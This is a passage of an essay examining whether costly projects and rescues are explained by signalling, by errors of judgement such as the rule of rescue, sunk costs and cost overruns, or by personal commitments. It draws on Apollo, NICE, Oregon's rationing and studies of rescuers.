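President Kennedy gave lofty public reasons for going to the Moon. In a speech at Rice University in September 1962, he said that Americans chose to do this and other such things "not because they are easy, but because they are hard". He said the goal would organise and measure the best of the country's energies and skills. He also spoke of new knowledge, new industries and the need for free countries to lead in space. He ended by quoting George Mallory's reason for wanting to climb Everest.

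Kennedy was blunter in private. On 21 November 1962 he recorded a meeting about NASA's budget with the agency's head, James Webb. Webb wanted American pre-eminence in space generally and would not call the Moon landing NASA's top priority. Kennedy insisted that it was. He said that unless the aim was to beat the Soviet Union, the country shouldn't be spending this kind of money, "because I'm not that interested in space". He wanted to show that the Americans had started behind and "by God, we passed them".

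The way Kennedy chose the goal fits signalling even better. Eight days after the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit in April 1961, he sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson a memo asking whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing on it, or with any other space programme that promised dramatic results. Wernher von Braun, NASA's leading rocket engineer, answered that the Soviets' existing rockets gave them a good chance of winning the easier contests. A landing would need a far larger rocket, which neither country had, so the Soviet lead would matter much less. In effect, von Braun recommended a task that the United States could do more easily than its rival. His forecast held up, since the Soviet Moon rocket failed in all four of its test launches.

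Webb and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, also made the case for prestige in a memo of May 1961. They wrote that great achievements in space symbolise a nation's technological power and organising ability, and bring prestige even where their scientific, commercial or military value is "marginal or economically unjustified". The people responsible for a costly project rarely state its hidden benefit so plainly.

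If the Moon landing was a signal, the United States had little reason to repeat it once the audience had received it. In 1970, within about a year of the first landing, NASA cancelled three later ones, although it had the rockets for them. Scientists still had much to learn from the Moon, and each additional flight would have cost little compared with what the country had already spent. But the Vietnam War and the near-disaster of Apollo 13 could also explain the cancellations, and NASA's budget had begun to fall before anyone reached the Moon.

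American voters were less impressed by Apollo than the monument theory might suggest. The historian Roger Launius found that in opinion polls throughout the 1960s, a majority usually said Apollo was not worth its cost, except in a poll taken around the first landing in July 1969. The signal may still have worked, because Kennedy was trying to impress foreign governments and undecided countries more than American taxpayers. But the polls do mean that the people paying for the project did not, on the whole, share the motive of the people who ordered it.

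Kennedy's motive may have been less simple than the tape suggests. In September 1963 he proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. A president who cared only about beating the Soviets would have had no reason to share the victory. He may have wanted to save money or to improve relations after the Cuban missile crisis. The offer could also have been a signal of generosity or confidence, but if competing and cooperating both count as signals, the signalling theory no longer predicts which one a president will choose.

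In April 2026 NASA's Artemis II mission took four people around the Moon without landing. A US executive order of December 2025 calls for a landing by 2028, and China aims for one by 2030. The order aims to assert American leadership, lay the foundations for a lunar economy, prepare for Mars and inspire young people. Leadership comes first, as it did in 1962. A landing may be a weaker signal of national power this time, because it would repeat a feat from 1969.

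### Work that nobody sees finished

Contributors who give anonymously, or who die long before a project is complete, look like counterexamples to signalling. The Sagrada Família in Barcelona has had many of both. Work on the church began in 1882, and Antoni Gaudí took charge the following year. He knew he would not live to see it finished, and is said to have remarked that his client, God, was in no hurry. He was still working on it when he died in 1926, with most of the church unbuilt. Workers completed the cross on its central tower in February 2026. At 172.5 metres, the church is the tallest in the world, but its main façade is still unfinished.

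Dying before the building was finished is only a small problem for the theory, because contributors could collect any reward for looking devout straight away. A mason's neighbours could see him at work, and a donor's priest could thank him in front of the congregation. Gaudí was famous well before he died. A building that takes a century also lets several generations contribute to its construction rather than just maintain it.

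Anonymous gifts are harder to explain as signals, because people can't think better of a giver they can't identify. Defenders of signalling can say that the donor was signalling to God or to himself, or that a habit of generosity formed in public carries over into private. All of these are possible, and the habit explanation can be tested, since it implies that people who grew up where others noticed their gifts should give more in secret. But if God counts as an audience, signalling can explain any anonymous gift. A fairer test would be whether gifts shrink when donors lose the chance to be named. If they do, some of the donors were signalling, and the gifts that remain need another explanation.

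The donors' beliefs suggest one explanation for the Sagrada Família. It is an expiatory church, funded by donations made to atone for sins. The anthropologist Manvir Singh argues that people adopt and keep traditions they judge useful for their own goals, whether or not the traditions work. Because people everywhere want similar things, such as health or a sleeping baby, societies with no contact develop similar healing rituals and lullabies. An anonymous donor who believes that a gift atones for a sin therefore has a reason to give even if no other person knows about it.

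A July 2026 commentary on Singh's article argues that traditions can last for reasons other than usefulness. On this account, ancestor worship and diagrams of the cosmos last because they fit the way people think and give them a sense of deeper grounding. People judge them by whether they make sense and hold together rather than by their results. Bradley's burial mounds could be an example. A mound shaped like an ancestral house may have been valuable because it put the dead where they belonged. Singh could answer that feeling grounded is one more goal for which people find a tradition useful. That would defend his account, but only by stretching "useful" to cover almost anything people like.

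### Where a motive comes from and what it is for

Singh and Trigger are partly answering different questions. Why people have a disposition, such as admiring difficult feats, is a separate question from why someone with money chose to fund a project or what the participants wanted. Signalling might be the right answer to only some of these questions.

Parental love shows that the reason a motive evolved can differ from what a person wants. It evolved because parents who cared for their children left more descendants. This doesn't mean that parents love their children in order to spread their genes, and most would be baffled by the suggestion. Similarly, loyalty to comrades may have spread because groups trusted and rewarded people who showed it. That would explain the motive's origin, but the helicopter crews who flew towards Hambleton could still have wanted only to rescue him.

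The economist Robert Frank gave a reason in 1988 to expect such motives to be sincere. Someone who is loyal only for the sake of his reputation will desert when he thinks he can get away with it, and other people try to detect this before they rely on him. Actually being loyal may therefore be the most dependable way to look loyal. If Frank is right, competition to send good signals would have produced people who are not thinking about signals, so a value that began this way can still be sincere.

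Sometimes the signal is what a person wants. One test is whether they would accept a substitute that sends the same message. Kennedy's 1961 memo shows that he would have, since he asked for any space programme that promised dramatic results and that the United States could win. He could have accepted a laboratory in orbit if it let the United States beat the Soviets, whereas a geologist who wanted rocks from the Moon would have had no use for one.

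## Costly projects and rescues as errors of judgement

On the error view, many costly projects and rescues are mistakes, which is why people struggle to justify the cost. Their backers later find that they misjudged the cost, or never asked what else the money could have done. Kennedy did not make this kind of mistake, since he knew what he was paying for and got it.

Calling a costly project or rescue an error of judgement is interesting only when the choice fails by the chooser's own standards. Otherwise, the critic may simply have different values, as when someone who sees no point in climbing thinks every climb is a mistake. A government might fail by its own standards if it approves a tunnel that it would have refused had it known the true price. A donor might do so by believing that all children matter equally but giving more to a child shown in a photograph. If these are errors, we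 should expect the government and the donor to change their minds once someone points them out.

### The rule of rescue

Medicine provides the best-documented cases, because health services have to decide openly how much to spend on saving a life. The medical ethicist Jonsen named the pattern the "rule of rescue" in *Bentham in a box* (1986). He thought that health planners were unwittingly imitating Jeremy Bentham when they calculated the effects and costs of each new technology. He had belonged to a group assessing a life-saving technology. The evidence suggested that the technology was not worth its cost, but the group could not bring itself to reach that conclusion.

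Jonsen used the term "rule of rescue" for the duty people feel to save an identified person in danger, even where the same resources would save more people elsewhere. He argued that people feel the same duty to provide artificial hearts and transplants as they do to throw a rope to someone drowning or send a team to search for someone trapped by snow. He thought this duty had great moral significance but seemed to have grown into a compulsion. He also noticed that people feel it only when a decision that leads to deaths is explicit. Few people object when a general budget leads to the same deaths.

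McKie and Richardson, in *The rule of rescue* (2003), distinguish between a preference for identifiable over statistical lives, a preference for saving lives over other treatment, and the horror people feel at letting someone die. They also consider whether duty or sympathy motivates the rule. The motive matters for the error view because a vivid case can easily distort sympathy, whereas people may believe in a duty after careful thought.

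Oregon encountered the rule when it tried to ration care openly. In 1987 the state stopped paying for transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people, at a time when many low-income residents had no basic care. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died while his family was still raising money for a bone-marrow transplant. The state then decided to cover more people by ranking treatments and paying for as many as it could afford. A commission's first list, based on cost-effectiveness, ranked surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, both of which can be fatal, about level with capping a damaged tooth.

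The arithmetic behind this had some logic. The physician David Eddy published figures of about $4,000 for an ectopic pregnancy operation and $38 for a tooth cap, so one operation cost as much as roughly 105 caps. But the commissioners could not accept the result, so they stopped using cost-effectiveness as the sole basis for the list and put treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery at the top. Some experts blamed the first list on poor data. David Hadorn, in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991), argued that the method itself was at fault, because it ignores the priority people give to saving a life in danger.

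The commissioners may not have broken any standard of their own, because someone can believe that every life counts equally without believing that 105 sore teeth add up to a death. Defenders of the error view can still say that the list was sound and that the commission lacked the courage to stick to it.

England chose the opposite policy. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. NICE's *Our principles* explains that money spent on one treatment is no longer available for other patients, who are "not known and not represented" when the committee meets. NICE therefore says that it "cannot apply the 'rule of rescue'". Under these principles, a treatment is generally good value if it costs less than £20,000 per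 QALY, although in December 2025 the government announced that the usual range would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000.

### The same budget spent in two ways

Suppose a health service has £300,000 left. It could spend all of it on a drug that would give a named patient with a fatal illness three more healthy years, or on a prevention programme for 1,000 people. The programme would reduce the number of them who die of heart disease from ten to seven, and the three survivors would each gain five healthy years.

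| | Drug for the named patient | Prevention programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| People saved | 1 | 3 |
| Healthy years gained | 3 | 15 |
| Cost per healthy year | £100,000 | £20,000 |

Anyone who chooses the drug on grounds of health alone must value one year of the patient's life at least as much as five years of other people's lives. Few people would defend that. Someone who chose the drug might instead say that they hadn't thought about the three people the programme would save. Nobody will ever know who those three are, including the three themselves, so they won't appear on the news. If the 1,001 people had to choose before learning which of them would be the patient, they would have good reason to prefer prevention, since it offers them five times as many healthy years on average.

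This is the best argument for treating rescues as errors, because it relies only on the belief that a life is worth the same whether or not anyone knows whose it is. It applies less well to Hambleton, since the men on the rescue helicopters were also known by name. He differed from them in that he was already in danger, while they might still come back safely.

### Donations to a named child

Psychologists have tried to reproduce the preference for known victims with small gifts. This identifiable victim effect is hard to isolate because donors usually know more about an identified victim and may be responding to the details. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) describes experiments that removed those details. In one, participants who had kept their money could share it with someone who had lost theirs, known to them only by a number. They gave more if the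 number had already been drawn than if it was about to be drawn. In an appeal for Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, people gave more when the charity had already chosen a family than when it had not, although the appeal never said which family. It is hard to think of a value that would justify this difference.

The best-known experiments tested whether people would correct the inconsistency. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) approached 121 people sitting alone in a Pennsylvania student centre and paid each $5 to fill in a survey about technology. Each person then received a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger affecting millions in Africa, and others showed a photograph of Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl from Mali. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining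 that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The lesson contrasted the $700,000 the public sent for "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a Texas well, with the weak reaction to the thousands of children who die in car accidents.

| Average gift | Statistics | Rokia |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| With the lesson | $1.26 | $1.36 |

The lesson removed most of the difference, but only by reducing gifts to Rokia. In another of the experiments, with 159 participants, people who saw only the statistics gave an average of $1.14, those who saw only Rokia's story gave $2.38, and those who saw both gave $1.43. Adding statistics about millions of other hungry people to Rokia's story therefore reduced donations. In a further experiment, people gave Rokia less after doing arithmetic problems than after describing their feelings, but neither task changed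 what they gave in response to the statistics.

The only bias Small and colleagues identified was donors' inconsistency in giving more to Rokia than to the millions in need. They did not claim that donors gave Rokia too much, since no fact settles how much someone ought to give. Donors could have corrected the inconsistency just as well by giving more to the millions. Small and colleagues also suggested that giving might fall if charities stopped using individual stories.

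These results have not held up well. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people gave, which explains about a quarter of one per cent of the variation between people. The effect was larger when the victim was, like Rokia, a single child shown in a photograph who was poor and not to blame for it.

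Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same experiments with a method that allows for journals' preference for positive results. The estimated correlation fell to 0.002. They also repeated two of the Rokia experiments in a preregistered study, asking about imaginary donations instead of real ones. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry on *Sympathy and callousness*. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations, and at most 0.3% within the margin of error. Another team repeated a related experiment with 1,835 Americans, comparing one sick child with a group of eight. They found no effect of identifying the children or of how many there were.

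So the evidence shows almost no general tendency to give more because a victim has a name and a face. Both replications used imaginary money, so there could still be some effect on real gifts, but the largest study in Lee and Feeley's collection measured real giving among 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004. People also gave real money to Baby Jessica, but she was trapped and in the news for days, and people remember her case partly because it raised so much money.

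Losing these experiments as evidence weakens the error view more than the rule of rescue. The rule concerns a person who will die unless someone acts, and the Oregon evidence for it did not depend on photographs. The experiments supported the error view because they seemed to show that a vivid face overwhelms people's judgement until they stop to think, which would explain how the mistake happens. If a face makes so little difference, people who favour rescue may be expressing something they believe.

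### Why large projects cost more than planned

The evidence of error is much stronger for large construction projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than expected. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. The same team later found that passenger forecasts for new railways were on average about twice the actual number of passengers.

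Flyvbjerg has since collected data on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

Flyvbjerg explains cost overruns in two main ways. Planners may be too optimistic, imagining how their own project will go instead of looking at how similar ones went. Or promoters may misrepresent the project, deliberately understating costs and overstating benefits to win approval. In 2002 he and his colleagues favoured misrepresentation. They argued that honest forecasters would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimated them, and would have learned from seven decades of overruns.

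Some cost overruns can be explained without optimism or lying. Suppose ten possible tunnels would each actually cost £1 billion, and honest engineers produce estimates ranging from £800 million to £1.2 billion. A government that picks the tunnel with the lowest estimate will go £200 million over budget, even though nobody was biased. This can't easily explain overruns in nine projects out of ten, but it means an overrun alone doesn't prove bad judgement.

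Misrepresentation also changes who made the error. When a promoter hides the true cost of a railway and gets it built, the legislators who believed him have made a mistake, but by his own standards he has not. Their vote shows that they wanted the railway at the price he quoted, but it is weak evidence of whether they would have wanted it at the real price.

An overrun does not show whether a project was worth building. The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973, ten years late, and cost A$102 million against an original estimate of A$7 million. The forecast was wrong, but a government that knew the true cost might still have wanted the building, and we cannot tell from the accounts whether it would have.

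### Sunk costs

People may also continue a project because they have already spent money on it. That money is gone whatever they do next, so it should not affect the choice. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), found that it often does. They asked people to imagine having bought a $100 ticket for one ski trip and a $50 ticket for another that they expected to enjoy more. The trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and neither ticket could be returned. Just over half chose the $100 trip.

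In another scenario, an airline had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar could not detect, and the work was 90% complete when a rival began selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the money to finish it. When a different group read about the same poor prospects without the earlier spending, only 10 of 60 would have invested. Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment in which they sold theatre season tickets at full price to some buyers and at a discount to others, chosen at random. Full-price buyers saw more plays in the first half of the season, about 4.1 compared with 3.3, but the difference disappeared in the second half.

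The answers about the plane are the most useful for understanding costly projects, because almost everyone who had not spent the money could see that finishing it was a poor investment. But people sometimes have a good reason to finish. A director who abandons a project may find it harder to raise money for the next one, and someone who finishes because they value keeping their word is not simply miscalculating. Later evidence is mixed. Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2007) found a small and erratic sunk-cost effect in a computer game where people searched for treasure and could pay to move between islands. Where the effect does occur, it could also explain why people in the laboratory task on goals stuck with the more demanding goal.

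### Hirschman's case for underestimating difficulty

The economist Albert Hirschman thought bad forecasts could have good results. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he described a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh, whose planners relied on nearby bamboo forests. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as it does every few decades. The managers found bamboo elsewhere in the country and began research on faster-growing plants, which left the mill with a more varied supply. If the planners had foreseen that the bamboo would die, they might never have built the mill.

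In his principle of the hiding hand, Hirschman argued that people underestimate their own creativity and therefore refuse tasks they could manage. If they also underestimate the difficulties, the two mistakes cancel out and they attempt things that turn out well. A climber or a Moon programme could benefit from ignorance of the difficulties in the same way.

Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested the idea in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016). They used data on more than 2,000 projects, whereas Hirschman had studied 11. If Hirschman was right, projects that cost more than expected should usually bring unexpected benefits large enough to make up for the extra cost. Only about 22% of projects fitted this pattern. In the rest, planners failed to foresee low benefits as well as high costs.

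The project scholar Lavagnon Ika has objected that this test misses Hirschman's point, which was about how people solve problems they did not foresee. The objection is reasonable in that comparing forecasts with results does not record what managers learned, or benefits that nobody had thought to forecast. But a planner cannot know at the start whether a project will be among the fifth that turn out well, and if most do not, ignorance is a poor policy even though it sometimes works.

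### Rescue as a principle

The rule of rescue can also be defended without relying on good luck. In the example above, the patient will certainly die without the drug. Each of the 1,000 other people has a 99.3% chance of surviving with the prevention programme and a 99% chance without it, so each stands to lose 0.3 percentage points. A defender can argue that fairness means comparing what each person stands to lose, and that the patient, who would lose her only chance of survival, has by far the strongest claim.

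Critics answer that the small risks add up to three deaths. The three people who die will lose as much as the patient would have, and not being able to name them in advance doesn't weaken their claims. A health service that saves a hundred patients in this way lets three hundred other people die. There is also something unfair about the rule, since whether a patient becomes widely known can depend on having a determined family or an appealing photograph.

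Another defence is that everyone benefits from living in a society that doesn't abandon people. Even a small benefit to each person could be enough. Choosing the patient means losing 12 healthy years. Spread over 60 million people, that comes to about six seconds each, and someone might gladly give up that much to know that others would try to save them. General Vogt made a similar argument about the morale of his airmen.

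But reassurance comes from a general policy, which costs far more than one case. A service that always paid for the drug would regularly forgo prevention, and some of the people who felt reassured would die as a result. The reassurance would be a genuine benefit if people knew this and still felt it. But if they felt safer only because they never saw the deaths from forgone prevention, the defence would depend on the kind of ignorance that proponents of the error view object to.

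Shepley Orr and Jonathan Wolff (2015) suggest that officials should use cost-effectiveness to decide which drugs and equipment a hospital has, and that doctors should then do everything they can within those limits for the patient in front of them. Patients keep much of the reassurance, because they can still trust their doctor not to weigh them against strangers. But this doesn't help the patient whose only hope is a drug the officials have refused, and she is the person for whom people want to make an exception.

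### Whether people change their minds

The error view depends on showing that people who favour a costly project or rescue would choose differently if they saw the comparison. NICE has come close to testing this with its Citizens Council, a panel of ordinary people who discuss moral questions about health spending. In 2006 the council voted 21 to 6 for a rule of rescue, according to The Pharma Letter's *Call to abolish UK's "barbaric" National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*. The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much* reports that members thought people in "desperate and exceptional circumstances" should sometimes receive more help than a purely utilitarian approach would justify. The council considered such a rule an essential mark of a humane society, but NICE rejected its advice.

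The council met again in November 2008 to discuss when NICE should pay more than its usual limit. NICE Citizens Council's *Departing from the threshold* records that only two of the 29 members present thought it never should. The question covered more than rescues, so the result is weaker evidence than the earlier vote. Still, most members wanted exceptions even though they had been asked to think about costs.

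NICE has made exceptions too. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* (Charlton, 2021) lists limits of £50,000 per QALY for some treatments at the end of life and between £100,000 and £300,000 for some very rare diseases. These limits favour groups of patients, not named individuals, so they are not strictly a rule of rescue. But they mean that NICE, whose job is to make the comparison, will sometimes accept far less health for the money.

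Donors may respond differently when they see the options together. According to the research blog Data Colada, Christopher Hsee and colleagues observed that separate groups offer about the same amount to help one needy child or twenty. When the same people say what they would give to one child and then to twenty, they offer more for the twenty. This looks like a correction, because people notice that the number matters and act on it. The Rokia result is harder to interpret, because donors who saw both the girl and the statistics gave less than those who saw only the girl. If their mistake had been to overlook the millions in need, the statistics should have made them more generous to those millions. They may have decided instead that $5 could achieve nothing.

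General instruction seems to do little to stop people from being influenced by sunk costs. Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics courses, which teach people to ignore past spending, were no less likely to be swayed by it. Still, governments are not always willing to pay whatever a project costs. In October 2023, after years of rising cost estimates, Britain cancelled the northern part of HS2, a high-speed railway, while continuing to build the southern part.

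People who change their minds after a lesson about bias were not necessarily wrong before. Such a lesson can make people feel foolish, and seeing the patient's face again might change their minds back. A better experiment would give the same people real money and accurate figures, vary whether they see the patient or the statistics first, and ask them again a few weeks later. If they settled on prevention whatever the order, the rescue would look like a mistake by their own standards. If they still chose the patient, knowing about the three other deaths, it would be hard to say what they had overlooked.

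## The view that some acts answer to commitments and not to outcomes

An official who still chooses the named patient after seeing all the figures may not be trying to produce the best result. He may think that he owes her an attempt, or that abandoning a dying person is something he does not do. If so, the count of healthy years cannot show he made a mistake, because it measures success at an aim he did not have. Mike Rosebeary's remark that helping someone in trouble was natural, with "no questions asked", sounds more like a commitment than a calculation. An economist and several philosophers have defended versions of this view, but they disagree about what a commitment is.

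### Sen on acting against one's own welfare

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. You feel sympathy when another person's suffering makes you feel worse, so relieving it also benefits you. You have a commitment when you think the suffering is wrong and are ready to act against it, even if it doesn't make you feel worse. In Sen's example of torture, someone sickened by the thought of it has sympathy, while someone who isn't upset by it but gives up his evenings to campaign against it has a commitment.

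The distinction between sympathy and commitment matters because economists often infer a person's welfare from their choices. This works when people act from sympathy, since helping makes them better off. But someone acting from commitment may choose an option they expect to leave them worse off than another available option, so the choice no longer shows what is good for them. Sen wanted to know whether people pursue their own interest in every act, and saw little point in arguing about whether to call committed behaviour rational.

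He illustrated this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is angry when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one the first would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one, he should be content. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought he ought to, even though he wanted the large one.

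This separates choice from the chooser's own welfare, but not from outcomes in general, since the campaigner still wants there to be less torture. Sen later made the stronger claim that people can act on goals that are not their own. In his example, an airline passenger lowers her blind so that a stranger can play a computer game, even though she thinks the game is a waste of his time. The philosopher Philip Pettit found this puzzling, because she seems to have made accommodating him one of her own goals.

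### Williams and Frankfurt on what a person cannot set aside

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to asking people to treat their deepest attachments as one item in a total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, in much of his work he tried to show how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their values and life-projects. He called the most important of these projects "ground projects". Most desires presuppose that a person will be alive, as when he wants dinner tomorrow because he expects to be hungry. A ground project, such as raising a child or finishing a cathedral, gives him a reason to want to be alive tomorrow.

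Williams argued from this that impartial morality can be too demanding. A theory that always requires the best overall result must sometimes require a man to give up his ground project for a slightly better result. But if the project gives him his reason to go on living, then without it he may have no reason to care about the result either. Williams thought it unreasonable to expect him to give up the project for the sake of that result.

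He also described a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A philosopher might defend the man by showing that morality permits people to save their wives in such situations. Williams replied that a husband who needed this justification would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would think only that she was his wife.

This is convincing about marriages but less helpful to the official with £300,000 to spend, because the patient is a stranger to him. Rosebeary had never met Hambleton either. Rosebeary might have had a ground project of never leaving an airman behind, but that commitment is closer to the general rule that Williams thought a husband should not need.

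The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that caring about something can make some acts unthinkable, so that a person cannot do them even though nothing external prevents them. For him, someone who cares about something wants it and also wants to keep wanting it. Frankfurt imagined a mother who decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she has found no flaw in her reasoning, but she discovers that she cannot will herself to do it.

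An addict may also be unable to do what he thinks best, but he would like to be rid of his craving, whereas the mother does not want to be someone who could hand over her child. Because she endorses this limit, it is part of her rather than an obstacle to her. Defenders of the error view could still say that she panicked. Her feelings a year later would be some evidence of whether she did, but if she kept the child, she would by then have many new reasons to be glad.

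### Anderson on what an act expresses

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson begins with how people value one another. We can love, respect or admire someone, and each attitude comes with standards for the behaviour that expresses it. She argues that an act makes sense if it adequately expresses an attitude that it makes sense to have. Outcomes matter because caring about people includes wanting things for their sake. But we primarily value the people themselves, and we usually care about states of the world because of them.

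Suppose a mountain rescue team climbs a dangerous face to recover a dead climber's body. Tipping the body over the edge and collecting it at the bottom would be less risky, and it would be the better plan if only the result mattered and the family would never find out. The rescuers would probably refuse, because treating the body as rubbish is incompatible with respecting the person. Nozick would count what the act expresses as symbolic utility, one more quantity to add to the others, whereas Anderson thinks it helps determine which acts are reasonable at all.

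These accounts can lead to different advice. Suppose a man has promised a dying friend to bring up her son, and a kind and capable couple offer to take over. If the man cares only about how the boy fares, he can accept. Sen would see a refusal as a commitment if the man expected to be happier without the boy. Williams would ask whether bringing up the boy had become part of what the man lives for. Frankfurt would ask whether the man could bring himself to let the boy go. Anderson would ask what letting the boy go would express, and it might not express disloyalty if the friend would have welcomed the couple.

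### Wolf on whether a project deserves devotion

To explain how a devoted person could be wasting her life, we also need a standard for what deserves devotion, which Susan Wolf supplies in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010). She argues that people often act out of love for something in particular, rather than for their own good or the good of the world, as when a parent stays up late sewing a costume for a school play. On her account, a life is meaningful when a person loves things worth loving and engages with them in a positive way.

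Wolf thinks an activity must be both worthwhile and engaging to give life meaning. Someone who does valuable work but finds it tedious gets little meaning from it. Wolf also imagines people absorbed in something pointless, such as copying out *War and Peace* by hand. The copyist might be perfectly happy, but Wolf would say the work lacks the worth she thinks it has. This mistake differs from misjudging the effort involved, since she could know exactly how many hours the copying will take and still be wrong about its worth.

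Wolf offers no complete theory of what is worth loving, and she does not think philosophers have any special authority to decide. This leaves mountaineering open to dispute. A climber can point to skill, beauty and courage, and a critic can reply that the summit is of no use to anyone. They disagree about whether climbing is worthwhile, not about whether the climber enjoys it. Frankfurt rejects worth as a standard for what we love. He thinks loving something is enough to make it important to the person who loves it.

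### Monroe's interviews with rescuers

Most of these arguments rely on imaginary cases, but the political psychologist Kristen Monroe looked for real ones. According to UCI News' *Of human bonds*, she began in 1988 as a believer in rational choice theory and wanted to know why it explained altruism poorly. Her book *The Heart of Altruism* (1996) compares entrepreneurs, who served as a baseline of ordinary self-interest, with philanthropists, heroes and people who rescued Jews in Nazi Europe. The review *Unlocal Hero* (2012) notes that she selected the rescuers from people who had received a medal from Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority.

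Monroe's later books each study a few people closely. *The Hand of Compassion* (Monroe, 2004) presents interviews with five rescuers. *Ethics in an Age of Terror and Genocide* compares a rescuer called Tony, who had worked in the Dutch Resistance and spent four years in hiding, with a bystander, a soldier who fought for the Nazis, a Nazi propagandist and an unrepentant political Nazi.

The rescuers told Monroe that they had no choice, and did not describe weighing costs against benefits. One said that there are things in life "you have to do and you do them". Monroe traced this to the rescuers' view of themselves as tied to everyone by a common humanity, which led them to see a fellow human being in someone a bystander would consider a stranger. One bystander had a hiding place in her house throughout the war and knew that her cousin was hiding from the Germans, but never thought of offering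 it to him.

This resembles Frankfurt's account, since turning people away seems to have been unthinkable for the rescuers. The rescuers also had time to reconsider, unlike people who react in a split second. Hiding someone could take years, and throughout that time they had to find food and deceive neighbours.

The interviews are less clear about whether rescuers got anything in return. A review of Monroe's work, *Past the Whirlpool of Selfishness*, lists benefits that her rescuers did not expect, including future favours, praise and relief from guilt. But Monroe told UCI News that altruists felt it would be "hard to live with themselves afterward" if they didn't act. Someone could help in order to avoid that feeling, but they might expect the feeling only because they already thought that refusing would be wrong. In that case, the guilt depends on the commitment and can't replace it as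 the explanation.

With so few people, it is also hard to know whether their view of themselves caused the rescues. Someone who has hidden a family for three years may come to see herself as connected to all humanity because of what she did. A much larger study by Samuel and Pearl Oliner, published in 1988, covered 406 rescuers, 126 non-rescuers and 150 survivors. First Things' *Remembering the Rescuers* concludes from this and similar research that rescuing depended mostly on character but also on circumstances. Some people with the typical rescuer's upbringing did nothing, and others without it saved lives. Fogelman reports in *The Rescuer Self* that researchers also disagree about whether early upbringing had much to do with how rescuers saw the danger to the Jews.

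### What Carnegie heroes say about their decisions

The Carnegie Hero Fund awards medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who voluntarily risk their lives to an extraordinary degree to save someone else. In *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) studied how such people decide, using published interviews in which 51 medal recipients described their decision. They cut the quotations, as far as possible, to why the rescuers acted, leaving out what they did.

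For comparison with the heroes' statements, Rand and Epstein used an earlier experiment in which people had written about a time when either intuition or careful reasoning had led to a good outcome. They took 25 statements of each kind, similar in length to the heroes' statements. They recruited 312 people online, who each rated 16 randomly chosen statements on a scale from 1 (fast and intuitive) to 7 (slow and reasoned). They also ran the statements through software that looks for words related to inhibition, on the theory that people who deliberate hold back their first impulses.

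| | Heroes | Intuitive controls | Deliberative controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 51 | 25 | 25 |
| Average rating | 2.61 | 2.84 | 6.23 |
| Share with words of inhibition | 13.5% | 8.0% | 40.0% |

On both measures, the heroes' statements differed clearly from the deliberative control statements but not from the intuitive ones. Christine Marty, a student who saved a 69-year-old from a car in a flash flood, said she was thankful she could "act and not think about it".

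A lack of time to think does not seem to explain the heroes' intuitive responses. Rand and Epstein asked another 106 people to read descriptions of the emergencies and estimate how long each rescuer had before it was too late. In 36 of the 51 cases, the typical estimate was at least a minute. The statements from those cases were still rated far more intuitive than the deliberative controls, and the ratings had no detectable link to the time available.

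So these heroes apparently did not stop to compare costs and benefits. They may still have cared about outcomes, just as a goalkeeper who dives without thinking still wants to keep the ball out of the net. Some were also aware of the danger. Kermit Kubitz, who fought a man with a knife in a bakery, recalled thinking that the man could kill him too. The study is evidence against the idea that rescuers consciously weigh costs and benefits, but the standard theory does not depend on that idea.

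### Modesty, selection and habit

Statements made afterwards are weak evidence of what someone was thinking. Rand and Epstein acknowledge that the heroes' descriptions may not match what went through their minds, and that strong emotion may have distorted their memories. Modesty could distort their accounts further, since saying "I had no choice" is also a way to turn away praise. When Monroe approached a man in California who had fought a mountain lion to save a toddler, he refused to discuss it, saying he had done nothing unusual and should not have received an award.

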